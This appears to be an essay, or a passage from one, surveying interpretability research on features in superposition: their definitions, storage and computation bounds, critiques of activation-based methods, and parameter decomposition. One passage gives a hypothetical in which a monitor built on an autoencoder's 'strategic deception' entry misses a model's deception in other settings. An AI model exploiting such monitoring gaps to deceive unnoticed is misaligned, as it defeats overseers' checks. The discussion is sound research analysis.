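Chris Olah proposed a broader definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He admits that the 2022 paper on toy models had treated two claims as one, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. Behaving linearly means that features combine by addition and that a stronger feature is the same vector made longer. Olah considers this the deeper claim, and it allows a feature to have more than one dimension. The time of year can then be a single feature, in which each date is a ray from the origin and distance along the ray gives the feature's strength.

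Probing and steering work just as well under this definition, because any one ray is still a direction. But there are infinitely many rays and no reason to single out twelve. Olah suggests continuity as one reason to prefer a single feature to several related ones, and by that standard the weekdays in Llama look more like seven features.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, define a feature without mentioning the network. For them it is a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between every two. For dates, the distance is the number of days by the shorter way round the year, so 31 December is one day from 1 January. They then make two assumptions about the network:

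- Each date has its own direction, and the direction changes continuously with the date. The directions must then form a closed loop that never crosses itself.
- For nearby dates, the cosine similarity depends only on the distance between them and falls as that distance grows.

Their main theorem follows in a few steps. The squared distance between the tips of two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. If two dates are a small number of days d apart, the second assumption makes their similarity roughly 1 − c·d² for some constant c, so their tips are about √(2c)·d apart. Adding up many small steps shows that the length of any path along the loop is √(2c) times the number of days it covers. A loop can therefore ripple through many dimensions and still keep distance proportional to the number of days, as long as distance is measured along the loop and not straight across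 it.

| Definition | What the time of year is | What happens between June and July |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Twelve features | One feature weakens and another strengthens |
| Multidimensional feature | One feature with many rays | The activation turns without changing length |
| Representation manifold | A circle of dates with distances in days | The activation follows a path whose length is proportional to the days covered |

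Modell and colleagues tested the prediction on text embeddings of dates from an OpenAI model. Distance along the loop correlated at 0.97 with distance in days. The years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 Small fit less well. They lay along a curve in almost perfect order, but recent years were too far apart. When the researchers measured time on a logarithmic scale that counts back from 2019, the year GPT-2 came out, the correlation rose to 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is about six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

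A logarithmic scale is plausible, but the researchers chose it after the simple scale had failed. With enough freedom to choose the distance, one could make almost any smooth curve fit the theorem, so the date result is better evidence than the year result. But the researchers had to reduce the date embeddings to a few principal components first, and they found clear structure in the components they left out. Olah had warned that such components may be essential to the geometry, even when they look like noise.

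### Could the feature be the wrong unit?

Smith mainly criticizes a view that could use any of these definitions. The view, which Smith calls the strong feature hypothesis, is that a network's whole computation consists of operations on features, and that people can understand each feature on its own. If so, a complete list of features would be a complete description of the model. The hypothesis matters in practice because one proposal for making AI safe is to list every feature and check whether each is dangerous.

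Smith accepts that many features are directions but thinks the strong hypothesis is probably false. A program may use a variable to count how many times a loop has run, even though the count corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a network had a similar feature, a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate it would probably be puzzled. A direction can also have different roles in different places. In small Pythia models, Smith found dictionary entries that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one circuit, although the texts that most strongly activated them suggested something more specific.

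Smith's deeper objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without explicitly representing it. A chess program may move its knights correctly through a collection of shortcuts, with no component that represents the rule. If so, looking for a "knight rule" feature is a mistake, however good the dictionary is.

Training a larger dictionary cannot settle how many features are still missing. Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet contained features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knows about individual coffee shops and street intersections. Olah reasons that each neighbourhood must have at least a hundred such places, so the 13 million features found so far may be a hundredth of the total or less. Smith replies that this follows only if the model needs a separate direction for everything it knows. A coffee-shop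 feature in a larger dictionary would fit Olah's account, but it could also be a combination of directions that the dictionary has memorised.

The strong hypothesis has the merit of being easy to refute. In a reply on the page *Aren't the MLPs in a transformer straightforward examples of this?*, Smith says that a structure that has a clear role in an algorithm but doesn't fit the feature model would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, and cites the weekday circles as a case against one-dimensional features. Smith also complains that people often rescue the hypothesis by making "feature" vaguer. Olah sees changing definitions as a normal part of research and recommends a book on how it helped mathematics. I think the new definition is acceptable because it still rules things out, such as a feature whose direction changes as it becomes stronger.

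### How much can a layer store?

The number of features a layer can store depends on how the network reads them. Compressed sensing gives the highest capacity. If k of m features are present at once and their directions are suitable, about a constant times k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover every combination of k features exactly. But the decoder has to search for the solution with the smallest total feature strength, which one layer of a network can't easily do.

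If each feature must instead be readable with a single dot product, more dimensions are needed. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that about k²·log m dimensions are enough to keep every reading within a fixed tolerance ε, for every combination of k features with values between −1 and 1. It also proves that no arrangement can work with far fewer dimensions.

The proof of this limit starts with a square table of how strongly each feature affects each reading. The table's rank, the number of independent rows it has, can't exceed d, but a table with values near 1 on the diagonal and tiny values elsewhere needs a high rank. So if d is too small, every large enough group of features must contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A theorem from graph theory then implies that some reading gets this much interference from at least 2k other features. At least k of them shift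 the reading in the same direction, so when those k occur together, the error is greater than ε. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each reading doesn't help much under such a strict requirement.

A network may not need to handle every combination of features. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, uses random directions and requires only that the readings be accurate with high probability for any one set of k features. About k·log m dimensions are then enough.

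Both papers give explicit constants, so we can compare them. Take a million features, a tolerance of 0.5 and no noise, with a 99% chance of success in Vompa's case:

| Requirement | Dimensions, 20 features present | Dimensions, 40 features present |
|---|---|---|
| Dot products, every combination | 88,000 | 354,000 |
| Dot products, one given combination | 3,100 | 6,100 |
| Best decoder, every combination | 216 × a constant | 405 × a constant |

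The first two rows give numbers of dimensions that are certainly enough, though fewer might do. Large language models typically have thousands of dimensions per layer, so they can meet the second requirement but not the first.

In the same formula, capacity is very sensitive to sparsity. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, Vompa's guarantee covers about 650 million features if 20 are present at once. If 40 are present, it covers only about 1,800. That is fewer than the 4,096 the layer could store at right angles, so the guarantee must be very loose in this case. Still, an estimate of how many features a model could have is of little use without an estimate of how many are present at once.

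Vompa's result also assumes that the directions are unrelated to which features occur together. In language models, related features clearly cluster. This may help with familiar combinations, as in the bag-of-words network, where "December" improves the reading for "Christmas". But Vompa points out that a model may also need to understand "Christmas in July", where the words that usually accompany "Christmas" are absent or misleading. I expect clustered directions to do worse than random ones on such phrases, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

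*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that features can have nearly parallel directions and hardly interfere. For example, if we take almost orthogonal directions of length 1 and add to each the same vector, of length 3 and almost orthogonal to them all, any two of the resulting directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Readings that use the original directions barely change. Interference depends on the angle between one feature's reading direction and another's writing direction, so high cosine similarity between dictionary directions doesn't prove that a network confuses those features.

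### How much can a layer compute?

Besides storing features, a network computes new values from them, such as whether two features are both present (their logical AND). *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* shows how a layer can compute far more of these ANDs than it has neurons.

In the paper's construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it becomes active only if at least two of its inputs are on. A neuron that reads inputs 3, 7, 12 and 40 is active when 3 and 7 are on, but also when 3 and 12 are on, so its activity alone doesn't show which pair is on. To find out whether 3 and 7 are both on, we average the activations of all the neurons that read both. Few of them also read 12, so a false signal from 3 and 12 is small in the average. This works only if few inputs are on at once.

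Large enough networks do achieve the savings, but the formulas can be useless at practical sizes. Shi and colleagues note that one width bound grows as the eighth power of a logarithm, which for a million inputs is about 25 billion. That is fewer neurons than the 500 billion needed to give each pair its own, but far more than any real layer has.

Errors also accumulate when one such layer feeds another, so the construction alternates computing layers with layers that clean up the signal. With sparsity fixed and logarithmic factors ignored, a network of width 10,000 could then imitate a Boolean circuit of width one million. Small disturbances to the activations should have little effect on a network that corrects errors. Researchers have found plateaus of this kind in GPT-2 Small, which is weak evidence that it corrects errors.

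In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Micah Adler and Nir Shavit prove a limit on how many features a network can compute. If a network design can compute any list of a million ANDs, in any order, just by changing its weights, then the weights must specify the order, which takes about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, the network needs at least 2.3 million weights, or one square layer about 1,500 neurons wide. In general, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, while the number they can store grows exponentially with n.

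The gap between storing features and computing them widens with scale. With only two features present at a time and the same tolerance as before, about 310 dimensions can store a million features, and about 420 can store a billion. Computing a billion ANDs in any chosen order takes a layer at least 60,000 neurons wide. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of weights is a better guide than the number of neurons to how many features a network can compute.

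The construction that Mendel worked on computes every pairwise AND with fewer neurons than Adler and Shavit's limit allows. Shi and colleagues explain that the two results are compatible because they concern different tasks. The limit applies to a design that must be able to perform any task in a large family, and a single task in that family could need far fewer neurons. Computing every pairwise AND is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify which ANDs to compute or in what order.

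Adler and Shavit also describe a network that nearly reaches their limit and makes no errors, but the basic version allows only a small, fixed number of inputs to be on at once. Allowing v of them multiplies the required network size by about v·2^v, ignoring a logarithmic factor. For v = 20, that is 21 million. Language models presumably compute with more than a few active features at a time, so they must either make some errors or use regularities that these Boolean tasks lack. The geometry of related features is a plausible place to look for such regularities, but none of these theorems uses it.

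### Are activations the right thing to study?

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* proves that in a wide enough layer with random weights, a suitable weighted sum of the neurons can read off the AND of any two inputs. Nobody trained the layer to compute ANDs, and no later layer uses them. A successful probe for "A and B" may therefore show only that the layer is wide. This could explain why researchers have successfully probed language models for arbitrary combinations of concepts with no obvious use.

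In January 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues generalized this kind of worry in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. Activations inherit structure from the data as well as from the network. A method that looks only at activations can't separate the two, so it may find features of the data that the model never uses. Mendel had made a similar point in a footnote to the earlier essay, noting that a dataset contains far more structure than any model uses and that an interpretability method may pick out structure that the model doesn't use.

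Stefan Heimersheim gives two hypothetical examples in a post on whether autoencoders find a model's own features. In the first, developers train a language model on text that excludes Wikipedia, and researchers then train an autoencoder on the model's activations for text that includes it. The autoencoder's dictionary will probably contain an entry for Wikipedia's citation style, though the model never learned to treat that style as special. In the second, an autoencoder trained on a model playing strategy games finds an entry for "strategic deception", but the model uses a broader feature for power dynamics, and deception happened to form a cluster in those games. Monitoring the model with this entry would miss deception elsewhere.

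The argument is strong against studying activations alone, but weaker against studying them together with interventions. Engels and colleagues moved the point for a weekday and the model's answer changed, which shows that something in that plane affects the output. But an intervention can work without isolating the model's own unit, since strengthening the "deception" direction would also strengthen part of the power-dynamics feature.

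Heimersheim proposes a stricter test. Someone is given five entries from a dictionary and five invented directions with similar properties, and must tell them apart without the dataset, using the model's weights and at most one prompt. This is easy in the 2022 toy models, because training visibly fits the weights to the feature directions. If nobody can tell them apart for a language model's dictionary, the entries may describe the text in the dataset better than they describe the model.

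### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, which contain everything the network learned, into components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be simple, and on any one input a few of them should be enough to reproduce what the whole network does. Braun, Bushnaq, Heimersheim, Mendel and Sharkey introduced the first version in 2025.

In the toy model with five features in two dimensions, for example, one can write the weight table W as the sum of five tables, each with one feature's column filled in and zeros elsewhere. If only the third feature is present, the third table alone gives the same result as W. Each component therefore corresponds to one feature and shows what the network does with it.

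In principle, this avoids the Wikipedia problem, because a concept that the weights don't handle separately shouldn't get its own component. The data still has some influence, because researchers have to choose the inputs on which few components should be active. If two mechanisms always operate together in those inputs, they could be merged into one component.

Braun and colleagues built a toy network to test the method but misjudged what it was computing. They trained the network, which had 50 neurons, to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. It did better than a network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, so they inferred that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. As Shi and colleagues recount, Bhagat and colleagues found in 2026 that part of the network's design had mixed the inputs together in the target. When they removed the mixing, the advantage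 disappeared.

A later version of the task removed the mixing and changed the loss. The network again handled half the inputs and dropped the others when trained with squared error, but it handled all 100 when trained with the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more. In that second case, each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. When the researchers moved one input's pattern of activity onto another input's neurons, the strongest output moved to the second input in every pair they tested. This network is a much better test case because people know how it works.

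Progress on scaling has been slower. In 2025, a successor method, stochastic parameter decomposition, needed less computation and was less sensitive to settings, but it was demonstrated on networks only slightly larger than the first ones. The repaired 50-neuron network has about 10,000 weights, while the Llama model used in many of the studies of months and weekdays has eight billion.
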